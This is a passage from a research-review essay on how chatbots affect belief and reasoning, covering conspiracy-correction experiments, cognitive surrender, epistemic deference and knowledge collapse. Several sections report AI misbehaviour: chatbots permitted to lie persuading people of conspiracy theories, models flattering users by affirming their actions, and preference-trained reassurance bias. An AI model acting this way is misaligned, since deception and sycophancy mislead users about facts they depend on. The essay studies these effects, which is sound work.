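| Chatbot had instructions to persuade without evidence or reasoned argument | 3.8 |

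Only the last version differed reliably from the standard one. The experiment could not detect differences smaller than about six or seven points, so the other features may still matter a little. In the second experiment, which used the newer GPT-5.2, belief fell by 14.6 points after a full conversation and 11.8 after a single tailored message, compared with 1.4 in a control group. There was no detectable link between the chatbot's efforts to build rapport and how much people changed their minds.

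Whether people think they are talking to an AI or a human also seems to matter little. Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with Large Language Models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, randomly told 955 participants that they were talking to either an AI or a human expert. Belief fell by similar amounts in the two groups, although a chatbot wrote the replies in both. Trust in AI does help somewhat. When Costello and colleagues pooled three experiments, each extra point of trust on a seven-point scale went with about two more points of belief change, but even people with fairly low trust changed their beliefs by more than ten points.

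These results only partly support the view that chatbots help people face facts. They suggest that many people will give up some of a strongly held belief when they hear a good argument against it, but they give little reason to think that people do so because a machine doesn't judge them. Participants changed their beliefs just as much when they thought they were in a debate. People may put a question to a chatbot because it won't judge them, but accept its answer because of the facts it gives. A human expert with the same facts might do as well, but few people can get an expert to spend eight minutes on their particular theory.

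### Politics, breaking news and false arguments

Later experiments tried the method on harder cases, including beliefs that people's political loyalties give them a motive to keep. Hopkins, Costello and colleagues (2026), in *Dialogues on Democracy*, studied 1,802 Republicans who believed claims of fraud in the 2020 US presidential election. Conversations with a chatbot lowered their confidence in those claims more than a plain statement that the claims were wrong did, and confidence fell most among the firmest believers.

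Conspiracy theories about recent events are harder to rebut because little evidence exists yet. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (Costello, Rabb and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments run within days of the attempt to assassinate Donald Trump in July 2024 and the killing of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. Compared with an irrelevant conversation, talking to the chatbot about the theory lowered belief by 7.0 points in the first case and 7.5 in the second (d = 0.38 and 0.37). It also lowered belief more than a list of the known facts did. Almost nothing was publicly known about the man who shot at Trump, and in conversations about that shooting the chatbot relied less on evidence and more on urging caution and asking people what would change their minds.

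It is unclear whether such conversations make people more careful next time. Two months after the first Trump experiment, police found another gunman on Trump's property. Among people who had talked to the chatbot, the odds of believing that the truth about this second incident would stay hidden from most people were about half what they were among others. But the conversations about Kirk had no detectable effect on what people believed about a mass shooting at a church a few weeks later.

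Chatbots can also persuade people of falsehoods. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, recruited 3,996 Americans who were unsure about a conspiracy theory and had chatbots that were allowed to lie argue for it or against it. Both sets of arguments changed people's beliefs substantially, and participants rated the chatbot that argued for the theory as more informative and more collaborative. Arguments against the theory produced more of the very large changes, and a later correction could undo the effect of the arguments for it.

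Chatbots told to use only accurate information were much worse at promoting conspiracy theories, and GPT-5.2 almost always refused to try. These safeguards are encouraging, but the experiment also shows that someone who changes their mind after talking to a chatbot has not necessarily faced a fact. They may have been persuaded by a fluent argument that they could not check. A confident but mistaken verdict that the business is doomed could persuade the shop owner as much as a correct one.

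### From confessing to being corrected

The two sets of studies support different steps of the argument. Those on embarrassment suggest that some people will tell a machine what they would hide from a person, and those on conspiracy theories suggest that people are often persuaded when a machine argues with them. No experiment described so far follows one person from bringing up a shameful problem of their own to hearing an unwelcome answer and accepting it.

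Someone can easily admit to avoiding a fact without going on to face it. The shop owner might confess to a chatbot that the statements are still in the drawer, then ask only for reassurance that many owners do the same. Confessing to an accountant would be more painful, but an accountant would probably ask to see the statements. In the experiments Kunda reviewed, expecting to defend a judgement reduced bias. If that applies here, an owner who answers to nobody may reach a conclusion less carefully, even while being more honest about the problem.

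Participants in the conspiracy experiments did not choose to have their beliefs challenged. They had joined a paid survey, and researchers assigned them a chatbot instructed to argue back. Very few left. In the second experiment of *Just the Facts*, about 5 percent of those in the full conversation dropped out after it began, compared with 2.4 percent of those who talked about an unrelated subject, a gap that could be due to chance. This suggests that most people can tolerate correction once it has started, at least when they are paid. It doesn't show that they would seek it out, and in their 2024 paper Costello and colleagues thought it unlikely that many entrenched believers would choose to talk to such a chatbot. An ordinary chatbot also might not argue back, since Cheng and colleagues found that models affirmed users' actions much more readily than humans did.

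Existing beliefs are also linked to how credible people find a chatbot. In *Countering climate misinformation with large language models* (Wang, 2026), American adults used ChatGPT to evaluate claims about the climate. Those who already accepted the scientific consensus tended to find the exchange more credible. This is a correlation, and sceptics may still have learned something. But if the people who most need correcting find the chatbot least credible, they may also be the least likely to consult it again.

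Conspiracy theories also differ from the owner's problem in what is at stake. Giving up a theory about the moon landing may be uncomfortable, but it doesn't close a business or end a marriage. The chatbots in these experiments also succeeded largely because they had more information than the people they were talking to. A chatbot can rebut a claim about the moon landing with facts from its training, but it has no comparable information about the shop.

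## The view that the main harm is thinking less, whatever the chatbot says

A franker chatbot would satisfy most people who worry about flattery. Other researchers think people lose something by getting an answer so easily, even when it is correct and unwelcome. Suppose the shop owner wonders whether the business can afford another employee. Without a chatbot, the owner would start on the sums, realise they don't know the shop's profit margin, and look it up. A chatbot can give a confident answer before the owner realises they don't know the margin, so they never learn it.

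In PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds*, Steven Shaw of the Wharton business school says public debate has focused on whether AI models are accurate, biased or capable. He thinks it has neglected what happens to people's own reasoning when they can outsource it so easily.

### A third system of thought

Psychologists often divide thinking into a fast, intuitive System 1 and a slow, deliberate System 2, which people turn to when they notice a conflict or feel unsure. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, add a System 3, which is reasoning that AI does outside the person's head. In their Tri-System Theory, a fluent answer from System 3 can replace an intuition, and it can also remove the doubt that would have led the person to use System 2.

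The theory distinguishes cognitive offloading, where the person keeps control of the reasoning, from *cognitive surrender*, where the person adopts the AI's answer with little scrutiny and never starts to deliberate.

| Route to an answer | What happens | The owner decides whether to hire |
|---|---|---|
| Intuition | System 1 answers | The owner feels that trade is too slow and decides against it |
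| Deliberation | Doubt brings in System 2 | The owner compares the extra wages with the takings |
| Cognitive offloading | System 3 helps while the person keeps reasoning | The owner has a chatbot total the wages, then makes the comparison |
| Cognitive surrender | After a brief first reaction, the person adopts System 3's answer | The owner asks whether to hire and does what the chatbot recommends |

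*Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026), a study of mathematics students, uses this distinction to explain why calculators and spreadsheets did not harm learning in the way chatbots may. A student with a calculator still has to decide what to calculate. Shaw and Nave think surrender can be rational, since deferring to a more accurate system can be the best choice, but they worry that people may not notice when or why they have deferred.

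### Experiments with planted errors

Shaw and Nave tested the theory in three experiments, using questions with a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known example, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people think of ten cents for the price of the ball, but the answer is five. Participants answered seven such questions, and most could consult a chatbot running on GPT-4o. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give either the correct answer or the tempting wrong one, chosen at random, with a short explanation. Its answer did not depend on what the participant thought, so flattery cannot explain the results.

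In the first experiment, 359 people answered questions in a laboratory, 121 of them without a chatbot. The others consulted one on slightly more than half of the questions. When they did, they followed 92.7 percent of its right answers and 79.8 percent of its wrong ones. People without a chatbot answered 45.8 percent of the questions correctly. Those with access to one got 71.0 percent right on questions where it was set to be correct, and 31.5 percent where it was set to be wrong.

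The 80 percent figure overstates the damage, because the chatbot's wrong answers were ones that people often give without help. If those who consulted it would otherwise have done as well as the group without a chatbot, the accuracy figures imply that about 81 in 100 of them got the question wrong when the chatbot misled them. About 54 in 100 would have got it wrong on their own, so the chatbot added about 27 mistakes for every 100 wrong answers that people saw. Overall, people with access to the chatbot answered about 51 percent of questions correctly, compared with 46 percent for people without it, even though the chatbot was wrong half the time.

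Access to the chatbot also raised people's confidence in their answers from 65.3 to 77.0 on a 100-point scale. Some of this increase was justified because they got more answers right, but accuracy rose by only about five points. People who happened to face more of the chatbot's wrong answers were not detectably less confident.

In the second experiment, with 485 people, Shaw and Nave gave about half of the participants only 30 seconds per question, expecting them to rely more on the chatbot. But the hurried participants consulted it on 50 percent of questions, compared with 54 percent for the others, and both groups followed its wrong answers about equally often. On the one question without a chatbot, the time limit cut accuracy from 46.9 to 32.6 percent. A correct chatbot more than made up for this: hurried people who used the chatbot at least twice got 71.3 percent right when it was correct,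 but only 12.1 percent when it was wrong.

The third experiment, with 450 people, tested whether people would think harder if they had a reason to. Half of them earned 20 cents and entry to a $20 lottery for each correct answer, and learned straight away whether they had been right. This half rejected 42.3 percent of the chatbot's wrong answers, compared with 20.0 percent for the other half. They also accepted slightly more of its right answers, 92.2 percent compared with 87.6, so they were better at telling the two apart, not just more suspicious. But they answered only 45.5 percent of questions correctly when the chatbot was set to be wrong, compared with 64.2 percent when they had no chatbot. Shaw and Nave tested payment and feedback only together, so it is unclear which helped.

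Across all the experiments (1,372 people, including a small online replication), trust in AI best predicted how much people's accuracy depended on the chatbot's. Those who trusted AI more gained more from its right answers and lost more from its wrong ones. People who enjoy effortful thinking or scored higher on a short intelligence test resisted its errors better. In the second experiment, about a third of participants used the chatbot once or never, and its errors had no detectable effect on their results.

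Following a wrong answer doesn't prove that somebody stopped thinking. Shaw and Nave counted every such case as surrender, and counted it as offloading when a person rejected the wrong answer and found the right one. By that measure, 73 percent of cases were surrender and 20 percent offloading. But someone who worked on the bat-and-ball problem, wrongly settled on ten cents and then saw the chatbot agree would also count as surrendering. The experiments also didn't compare the chatbot with a human adviser or a printed answer sheet, so they show that people often accept a chatbot's wrong answers, but not that AI affects reasoning differently from other sources people trust.

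### Losing "I don't know"

If easy answers remove doubt, people with a chatbot should be less willing to admit that they don't know. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, tested this in five experiments with 3,132 people. They asked six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a cartoon turtle, and chose details that their AI model, Step 3.5 Flash, almost always got wrong. Participants could always decline to answer.

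Participants with access to AI chose whether to see its answer in the first four experiments, but saw it automatically in the last one. The last three experiments paid some participants 10 cents for each correct answer and deducted 10 cents for each wrong one, with no deduction for declining to answer. The table gives the average share of questions that people declined to answer.

| Experiment | Money at stake | Declined without AI | Declined with AI |
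|---|---|---|---|
| 1a (314 people) | No | 36% | 6% |
| 1b (310 people) | No | 44% | 3% |
| 2 (812 people) | No | 17% | 1% |
| 2 | Yes | 21% | 2% |
| 3 (843 people) | No | 32% | 2% |
| 3 | Yes | 41% | 8% |
| 4 (853 people, AI answer always shown) | No | 35% | 1% |
| 4 | Yes | 39% | 7% |

In the last three experiments, when no money was at stake, people with AI attempted more questions but got 9.2 percent right, compared with 27.5 percent for people without it. So the AI's answers must have replaced some correct answers that people would otherwise have given. This is surprising because, as Marcoccia and colleagues note, people usually give other people's advice too little weight.

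People in the second experiment also rated their confidence in each answer. When they had no AI and no money was at stake, their confidence averaged 29.6 out of 100, close to the 28 percent of questions they got right. With AI, it averaged 75.9, although they got only 10 percent right. When money was at stake, the averages were 37.7 without AI and 73.5 with it.

Putting money at stake made people in the third experiment somewhat more careful. It reduced the average number of questions on which they asked for the AI's answer from 5.27 to 4.53 out of six, and raised their accuracy from 11 to 16 percent. Marcoccia and colleagues had expected AI to weaken the effect of money on people's willingness to decline, but found no sign of this. They conclude that AI affects people's willingness to use their own judgement but not their ability to do so. On the reported averages, a participant with money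 at stake would still lose about 36 cents over the six questions with AI, compared with about 3 cents without it.

When no money was at stake, participants had no incentive to admit ignorance rather than copy the AI's answer, so those results may be weak evidence of how people judge what they know. The results with money are more informative, but even then participants could not have known that the model was nearly always wrong. Marcoccia and colleagues argue that the model's unreliability rules out sensible delegation as an explanation. But whether it was sensible to defer depends on what participants had reason to expect, and many of them may have used chatbots that are usually right. Three more capable models that the researchers tried often answered these questions correctly, though all three failed on the hardest one.

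Marcoccia and colleagues also suggest that a chatbot might remove more doubt than a search engine because it usually gives one decisive answer. A search can turn up sources that disagree, which gives people a reason to pause. Their experiments did not test this explanation, since no participants used a search engine instead.

### Misjudging one's own score

People who rely on AI might also misjudge how well they are doing. In *Performance and Metacognition Disconnect when Reasoning in Human-AI Interaction* (2024), Fernandes, Villa and colleagues asked 246 people to solve 20 logic problems from the Law School Admission Test. Participants had to send GPT-4o at least one message about each problem. They got 13.0 problems right on average but thought they had got 16.5. In an earlier study, people without AI had averaged 9.5.

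The university where several of the researchers work announced the results under the title *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance*. A second experiment by the same team, with 452 people, does not support that claim. On average, participants with AI got 13.3 problems right and thought they had got 17.1, while those without it got 9.7 right and thought they had got 13.6. Both groups overestimated by nearly four problems. They were also about equally poor at telling which of their answers were right, even though the researchers promised a bonus for accurate estimates.

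Without AI, the weakest performers overestimated their scores by much more than the strongest, a pattern known as the Dunning-Kruger effect. The difference was smaller with AI. People with more technical knowledge of AI overestimated slightly more, so teaching people how chatbots work may not be enough to make them better judges of their own results.

The model also made more mistakes than a current one would. GPT-4o working alone got about 13.7 of the 20 problems right. Ku (2026) has since reported, in *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, that a language model answered every question correctly on an official version of the test. Someone who copied that model's answers and guessed they had scored 17 out of 20 would probably be underestimating their score. They might understand the problems no better than before, but these experiments measured only the scores people got with help.

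### What automation research adds

Psychologists were studying automation bias long before chatbots. They distinguish errors of omission, in which people miss a problem because a machine did not point it out, from errors of commission, in which people follow a machine's wrong recommendation despite evidence against it. Shaw and Nave regard cognitive surrender as broader than either, because the person stops deliberating altogether. But their experiments mostly measured errors of commission, so the results support automation bias more strongly than cognitive surrender.

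The older research also helps explain why payment and feedback had an effect. Marcoccia and colleagues cite a study by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick in which people held accountable for accuracy relied less on an automated aid and made fewer errors of commission. This fits Kunda's point about people who expect to defend a judgement.

### Slowing people down

One remedy is *cognitive forcing*, which interrupts automatic acceptance of the AI's answer, for example by requiring people to commit to a first guess before they see it. *AI Watchdog* (2026), which reviews this research, reports that cognitive forcing has reduced automation bias more reliably than explanations have, at least in single decisions. But in a study of 373 people assessing psychiatric patients' risk of violence, three forcing methods failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations, particularly among people who do not enjoy effortful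 thinking.

Communications of the ACM's *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think* describes a similar pattern in research at Harvard, where people who were already inclined to think hard benefited most. The remedy may therefore do least for the people most likely to follow a wrong answer. The article also quotes a warning that consumers usually abandon systems that demand mental effort, so a company that made its chatbot ask for a first guess could lose customers to a competitor whose chatbot answered immediately. The shop owner could still write down an estimate before asking, without any change to the software.

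*AI Watchdog* reviews five studies with 731 people in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than solving the problem. If a chatbot tells the shop owner that rent takes up a third of sales and points to the relevant lines in the accounts, the owner can check this in a minute. A long explanation of why the local market will recover would be much harder to check, and might only make the answer more convincing.

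Placing the evidence beside the answer also makes checking easier. Warren and colleagues showed 208 people eight factual claims, each with an AI verdict and two documents they could open with a click. The AI was wrong on half of the claims. Participants accepted its verdict 73.4 percent of the time when it was right and 35.7 percent when it was wrong. Sixty-four percent of them opened both documents for every claim. In earlier studies that offered only links to outside sources, 10 to 28 percent of people clicked on them.

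These participants were much more selective than Shaw and Nave's, but the documents may not be the reason. Everyone in the study had access to them, so there was no comparison group without evidence. Having to choose between using the AI's verdict and doing more research may itself have encouraged doubt. Participants who trusted the AI more also tended to use the evidence less.

People might also learn to be more careful without any special design. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) considers the objection that these effects are modest and will fade with experience, as they did when people learned how far to trust search engines. It replies that people evaluate search results themselves, whereas AI agents carry out tasks for users, who are expected to approve long sequences of actions. That reply applies less well to a chatbot that only answers questions.

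In Shaw and Nave's third experiment, people rejected far more wrong answers when they were paid for accuracy and learned after each question whether they had been right. This gives some support to the optimists, but people rarely get such prompt feedback in everyday life. A shop owner who hires someone on a chatbot's advice may wait a year to find out whether the business could afford the hire, and even then a bad result could have other causes.

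### From puzzles to unwelcome facts

Researchers had to plant errors to see whether people would follow them, so the results are a poor guide to how often people follow a chatbot's errors in ordinary use. The chatbot was wrong half the time in Shaw and Nave's experiments and almost always in those of Marcoccia and colleagues. In the team question-answering games described earlier, where the AI's mistakes were not planted, wrong answers rarely misled players who had started with the right answer. If people behaved as they did in Shaw and Nave's first experiment but the chatbot was wrong only once in 20 answers, it would add one or two mistakes for every 100 answers they looked at, and prevent many more. However, rare errors may be harder to catch, because research on automation has found that people check a machine less as they come to trust it.

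The low stakes in these experiments could also make people's reliance on chatbots look higher or lower than it is in real decisions. Few people would think hard about a cartoon turtle to earn ten cents, and the shop owner has much stronger reasons to check an answer that could cost thousands. But a real decision may be harder to check than a puzzle, and the owner may be tired or frightened. Payment reduced reliance in both sets of experiments but didn't eliminate it, and neither set tested sums large enough to show what happens when a livelihood is at risk.

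None of these tasks contained a fact that participants wished to avoid, since they had no stake in whether the ball cost five cents or ten. People who care about the answer tend to judge unwelcome evidence more harshly, as both sides did in the death penalty experiment. If the owner reacts in the same way, he or she might think harder after an instant warning that the shop is failing, but would leave instant reassurance unchecked. Easy answers would then do the most harm when they were flattering, and the harm from thinking less would be harder to separate from the harm from flattery than this view implies.

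Doubt also has a different role when the truth is unwelcome. "I don't know" was often the most accurate answer people could give to questions about films, but an owner whose bank statements are still in the drawer can use it to avoid finding out. A chatbot that made the owner less willing to stay undecided might lead them to accept a wrong answer, though it might also end months of avoidance.

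## The view that depending on a reliable source is ordinary and can be rational

People who hold this fourth view think the worry about chatbots often rests on an ideal of self-reliance that nobody meets. Someone who hires an accountant thinks less about the accounts, and few people would call that a failing. Similarly, an owner who believes a chatbot's assessment of the shop without reading the financial statements may be doing nothing unusual. Whether that is reasonable depends on whether the chatbot is trustworthy.

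### Hardwig's argument

Hardwig (1985), in *Epistemic Dependence*, begins by listing things he believes without having the evidence, such as that smoking causes lung cancer and that his car stalls because of its carburettor. He can imagine collecting the evidence for any one of these beliefs, but not for all of them, because life is too short and much of the evidence makes sense only to people with long training.

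Hardwig describes two people, A and B. A has evidence that a claim is true. B has none, but has good reasons to believe that A does. He argues that B can then rationally believe the claim too. B's reasons show that A has done the necessary inquiry, but they add nothing to the case for the claim itself, so a chain of people who rely on one another must end with someone who has the evidence.

Hardwig thinks this holds even if B could never do the inquiry, assess A's evidence or understand it. Otherwise, he points out, people would become less rational as their society learned more, because each person could check a smaller share of its knowledge. Scientists depend on each other in the same way. Hardwig describes a 1983 particle physics paper with 99 authors, many of whom would not know how their colleagues had arrived at a given number in it.

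He goes further and claims that thinking for oneself is sometimes less rational than relying on others. He calls the ideal of always thinking for oneself "romantic", because anyone who followed it would end up with crude and untested beliefs. A patient who doubts a doctor can ask other doctors, but that means relying on more experts. The patient can also raise objections, but the doctor is better placed to judge them.

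Hardwig allows that a layperson can reasonably refuse to defer to an expert who is biased, lying or covering for colleagues. Such faults matter more to laypeople than to other experts, who can test the arguments directly. When the best experts disagree, he says, a layperson should suspend belief or, if that is impossible, accept that their choice has no rational basis.

### From experts to chatbots

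Hardwig assumed that the source being relied on has good reasons for its belief, and philosophers dispute whether a chatbot has any. Hila (2024), in *The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models*, argues that chatbots reliably pass on information that people have already justified, without understanding the justification. On this account, a chatbot's explanation of a tax rule traces back to somebody who has read the law. The account fits less well when a shop owner uploads the shop's bank statements, because no expert has examined them and any inquiry into them must be the chatbot's.

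Others, including Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026) in *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*, think that a source needs only to be reliable. Mallory suggests in *Fictionalism about Chatbots* that trusting a chatbot may sometimes be more rational than trusting a person. People rely on thermometers without supposing that a thermometer has reasons for its readings. But they have good evidence that thermometers work, and a thermometer measures only temperature.

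### Replacing one's own reasons or adding to them

Suppose the owner has good reason to think a chatbot is better than they are at judging whether a shop can afford another employee. The chatbot says yes, but the owner feels that trade is too slow. Two accounts of deference differ on how the owner should treat that feeling.

Zagzebski (2014), in *Epistemic Authority and Its Critics*, argues that an authority's belief should replace a person's own reasons, which she calls pre-emption. A source is an authority for someone who conscientiously judges that they are more likely to reach the truth by believing it than by working the matter out themselves. Even a satellite navigation system can qualify. The main argument for pre-emption is that if the chatbot has a better track record than the owner, an owner who follows the feeling instead will usually be choosing the worse guess. On this account,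 the owner should believe that the shop can afford the employee and stop counting slow trade as a reason to doubt it.

The philosopher Arnon Keren objected that people can also suspend judgement, which at least avoids error. Zagzebski replies that an authority can suspend judgement too, by saying that the evidence is inconclusive, and that its followers should then do the same. With a chatbot, that reply works only if the chatbot indicates when its answer is uncertain. Jäger (2016), in *Epistemic Authority, Preemptive Reasons, and Understanding*, finds pre-emption especially implausible when the person and the authority already agree. A shop owner who had correctly worked out that the shop was losing money would have to replace that reasoning with the fact that the chatbot gave the same answer.

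Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, defends the other account, on which an AI system's answer is a weighty reason that users add to their own. Lange thinks pre-emption is riskier with AI than with human experts, partly because a system that is usually right can look infallible and shows no hesitation when it is wrong. Users should still defer by default to a system with a well-established advantage, but should hold back in four situations:

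- The question falls outside the area in which the system has proved reliable.
- The system has shown bias or made the same kind of error repeatedly.
- An equally reliable person or system disagrees.
- The user knows something that the system probably didn't consider.

An owner who hasn't told the chatbot that their largest customer is about to move away is in the last of these situations, but an owner with only a vague feeling about trade should normally defer to the chatbot.

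In practice, then, the two accounts often lead to the same advice. Zagzebski also lets people make exceptions. A believer may decide that their church is no more likely than they are to be right about one particular teaching, though making many such exceptions would weaken the church's authority. The bigger difference is that users must keep thinking about the subject to notice Lange's four situations, which Lange hopes will stop experts from losing their skills. Lange also believes that few current AI systems have earned default deference. Medical imaging systems that have passed rigorous clinical tests come closest.

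### When second-guessing helps

Whether a user should ever overrule a more accurate source depends on how well they can spot its mistakes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a chatbot answers 85 percent of questions correctly. A user alone answers 60 percent correctly, both among the questions the chatbot gets right and among those it gets wrong. When users reject the chatbot's answer, they give their own. The table shows the results for 100 questions.

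| What the user does | Correct from following the chatbot | Correct after rejecting its right answers | Correct after rejecting its wrong answers | Total correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always defers | 85 | 0 | 0 | 85 |
| Rejects half its wrong answers and 5% of its right ones | 80.75 | 2.55 | 4.5 | 87.8 |
| Rejects half its wrong answers and 20% of its right ones | 68 | 10.2 | 4.5 | 82.7 |

On average, rejecting a wrong answer gains the user 0.6 of a correct answer, and rejecting a right one loses 0.4. Because the chatbot gives many more right answers than wrong ones, second-guessing it helps only if the user is at least 3.8 times as likely to reject a wrong answer as a right one. The case for deferring gets stronger as the source gets more accurate, since that ratio would have to be nearly 13 with a chatbot that was right 95 percent of the time.

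Some people can do better than the lower figure. In Shaw and Nave's third experiment, participants who received payment and feedback were 5.4 times as likely to reject a planted error as to reject a right answer. The others were 1.6 times as likely, so by this arithmetic they would have done better to defer to a chatbot that was right 85 percent of the time.

The assumption that the user is right 60 percent of the time in every case also matters, because a question that misleads a chatbot may mislead people too. If the user were right only 30 percent of the time when the chatbot was wrong, the 87.8 in the table would fall below 86, and second-guessing the chatbot would hardly be worth the effort. But a user with information that the chatbot lacks could be right far more often than 60 percent of the time when the chatbot is wrong. The owner who knows that a large customer is leaving has a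 much better reason to overrule the chatbot than one who only feels doubtful.

### Judging whether a chatbot is reliable

A real user doesn't know the 85 percent figure. *On trusting chatbots* (Magnus, 2025) argues that the usual ways of judging a source work badly with chatbots. An established source has authority, but Magnus thinks a chatbot cannot have any because it has no concern for the truth. An expert's style is normally some evidence of knowledge, since people who learn to write like accountants tend to learn some accounting, but a chatbot can imitate the style without the knowledge. Readers can dismiss obviously absurd answers, but a plausible one may be a guess presented as fact.

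People also test a source on things they already know. This works when a source that is reliable on those things is likely to be reliable on things they don't know. But ChatGPT could give Magnus a fairly good answer about a well-known argument in the philosophy of science, then a completely wrong one about a closely related thesis. Comparing several sources takes time, and Magnus thinks that asking several chatbots is little better than asking one. Magnus also does not expect a published accuracy rate to settle whether to trust a chatbot, because accuracy varies with the model, the topic and the wording of the question, and companies keep changing their models.

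Some of this is out of date, because Magnus's examples come from ChatGPT 3.5 in 2023, when a judge fined two lawyers for citing court decisions that ChatGPT had invented. That version could not search a legal database. Newer systems can search the web, which makes some of their answers easier to check. The perfect law school admission test score that Ku reported also makes it harder to argue that a chatbot only sounds like an expert. Marchal and colleagues want AI systems to earn trust through demonstrated competence, claims that others can test, and records of where information came from.

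Hardwig's patient has the same difficulty with a doctor and has to rely on what other doctors say. Researchers can similarly test chatbots by measuring how often they answer tax questions correctly. Magnus's objection is much harder to answer for personal questions, because nobody has a set of correct answers about who was at fault in a quarrel.

### A source that adapts to the listener

Hardwig's exception for biased experts also applies to sycophantic chatbots. A chatbot can have a good overall record and still be unreliable about the facts that a user least wants to hear. Suppose a user asks 100 questions, and the true answer is welcome for 75 and unwelcome for 25. If the chatbot gets 97 percent of the first group right but only 49 percent of the second, it is right 85 percent of the time overall. But on the second group, a user who always deferred to the chatbot would do worse than one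 who ignored it and was right 60 percent of the time.

A user who knew about this bias could correct for it. If every question has a welcome and an unwelcome answer, reassurance from this chatbot raises the probability that the truth is welcome only from 75 to 85 percent, while a warning raises the probability that it is unwelcome from 25 to 84 percent. The user should therefore give an agreeable chatbot's warnings much more weight than its reassurances.

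Human advisers can have the same fault. An accountant, for example, may soften bad news to keep a client. Lange suggests that AI systems may escape some of these conflicts of interest because they don't feel social or economic pressure, but preference training can produce a similar bias. Motivated reasoning may also push the user's own accuracy on unwelcome truths well below 60 percent. If it were 40 percent, even this biased chatbot would be an improvement.

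The owner can reduce the problem by asking a question that doesn't reveal the answer they hope for. That may not be enough if the chatbot remembers earlier conversations. Guingrich, Mehta and Bhatt (2026) argue in *Belief Offloading in Human-AI Interaction* that memory makes a chatbot's answers more likely to match beliefs the user has already expressed.

### Many people, one source

Guingrich and colleagues distinguish delegating an inquiry from offloading a belief. A person delegates an inquiry by asking a chatbot to collect the arguments for and against a policy and then deciding what to think, but offloads the belief if they endorse the policy mainly because the chatbot did. Guingrich and colleagues worry about offloading partly because most users rely on one of a few models, so many people could come to share the same mistake without discussing it. Their paper is conceptual, and they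 leave the size of the effect an open question.

A shared source also weakens Hardwig's method of checking one expert by asking others. Suppose the owner asks three advisers, each right 85 percent of the time, and goes with the majority. If their errors are independent, the majority is right 94 percent of the time. If all three repeat the same chatbot's answer, the majority is right only 85 percent of the time, the same as one adviser, but the owner may mistake their agreement for confirmation.

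Widespread deference could also leave fewer people doing the inquiries that Hardwig's chains depend on. *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) examines this possibility in a theoretical model. In the model, good decisions require both general knowledge, such as how business loans work, and knowledge of one's own situation. People who make an effort to learn gain some of each, and some of the general knowledge reaches others. Accurate personal advice from AI improves users' decisions at first, but it also gives them less reason to make that effort, so they contribute less to what everyone knows.

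Kallel and El Louadi (2026), in *The tragedy of the cognitive commons*, reduce the process to a short equation:

G′ = (1 − δ)G + λe

Here G is the present stock of general knowledge, G′ is the stock in the next period, and δ is the share that people lose in between. The average effort to learn is *e*, and λ is the rate at which effort adds to the stock. The stock settles at λe/δ, where gains and losses balance, so if people permanently halve their effort, the stock eventually halves too. In the full model, the loss of general knowledge also makes effort less rewarding, so people cut their effort further. If they respond strongly enough and the AI's advice is accurate enough, general knowledge disappears. Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar call this "knowledge collapse".

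The model shows that such a collapse is possible, but not that it is happening. Kallel and El Louadi object that the result depends on how sharply people reduce their effort, for which the model provides no estimate. People might also use the time they save to work on other problems and share what they learn. Questions on Stack Overflow, a public site where programmers help each other, fell by about a quarter relative to comparable sites in the six months after ChatGPT's release. But programmers may have moved the same discussions to private chats.

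AI can also produce knowledge. In a model by Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, some general knowledge always survives when AI generates new data without human effort, but the danger remains unless such data can fully replace human learning. Better ways of pooling what people learn always help in this model. But *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge*, another theoretical paper, by Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, shows that replacing specialised systems with one global system makes people's beliefs less accurate on at least one subject.

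These arguments support preserving independent sources for society as a whole, but they give the owner little reason to reject an accurate answer about the shop. As with overfishing, a choice can make sense for each person even when it does harm if everyone makes it.

### Knowing a truth and accepting it

Hardwig limited his argument to claims for which there is evidence. It clearly covers the claim that the shop lost money last year. It applies less clearly to the claim that the owner neglected the shop out of fear, because much of the evidence is in the owner's memory and the chatbot has only what the owner chooses to tell it. On such questions the owner is not simply a layperson consulting an expert, but may still judge the evidence badly, especially if they dislike the conclusion it supports.

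Even a correct answer may not give someone understanding. In *Moral Testimony*, Hills (2013) discusses why it can seem wrong to take somebody's word on a moral question. Two possible reasons are that people should try to gain moral understanding of their own and that deferring may damage their character. Someone who learns from a chatbot that they treated a friend badly may not understand why their behaviour was wrong, and may then struggle to apologise properly or avoid doing it again.

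A blog post, *testimony and moral understanding* (2013), agrees that testimony provides at most knowledge, not understanding, but denies that this makes relying on it bad. Ignoring a reliable source wouldn't necessarily help anyone understand the matter better. Zagzebski likewise thinks people can be justified in taking moral beliefs on authority, and that others can help them towards an understanding that testimony alone cannot give. A chatbot could help the owner like this by going through the accounts and asking which costs had risen faster than sales.

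In *Epistemic Authority*, a review of Zagzebski's 2012 book of the same name, Baril suggests that working out one's own beliefs on important matters may be part of living well. Baril also questions Zagzebski's idea that rational people try to bring their beliefs, feelings and desires into harmony, since someone could achieve harmony by believing whatever is comforting. Baril gives the example of Stella in *A Streetcar Named Desire*, who refuses to believe that her husband raped her sister. Zagzebski could reply that beliefs also have to survive later experience, and an owner who found peace in a chatbot's reassurance might lose it when the next bill arrived. But Stella's case shows that a person can hear the truth from someone who was there and still not accept it.

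Guingrich and colleagues ask whether people can offload beliefs that define who they are, or whether the idea makes no sense. Part of the answer may lie in their own account, in which offloading a belief includes acting on it. If a chatbot tells a shop owner that the shop is failing, and the owner agrees but signs a new five-year lease as if nothing were wrong, the owner has not faced the fact, however reliable the chatbot is. An owner who takes the chatbot's word and starts planning to close the shop has faced much of it, even if they can't follow the accounts.

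## Do people choose to hear unwelcome things?

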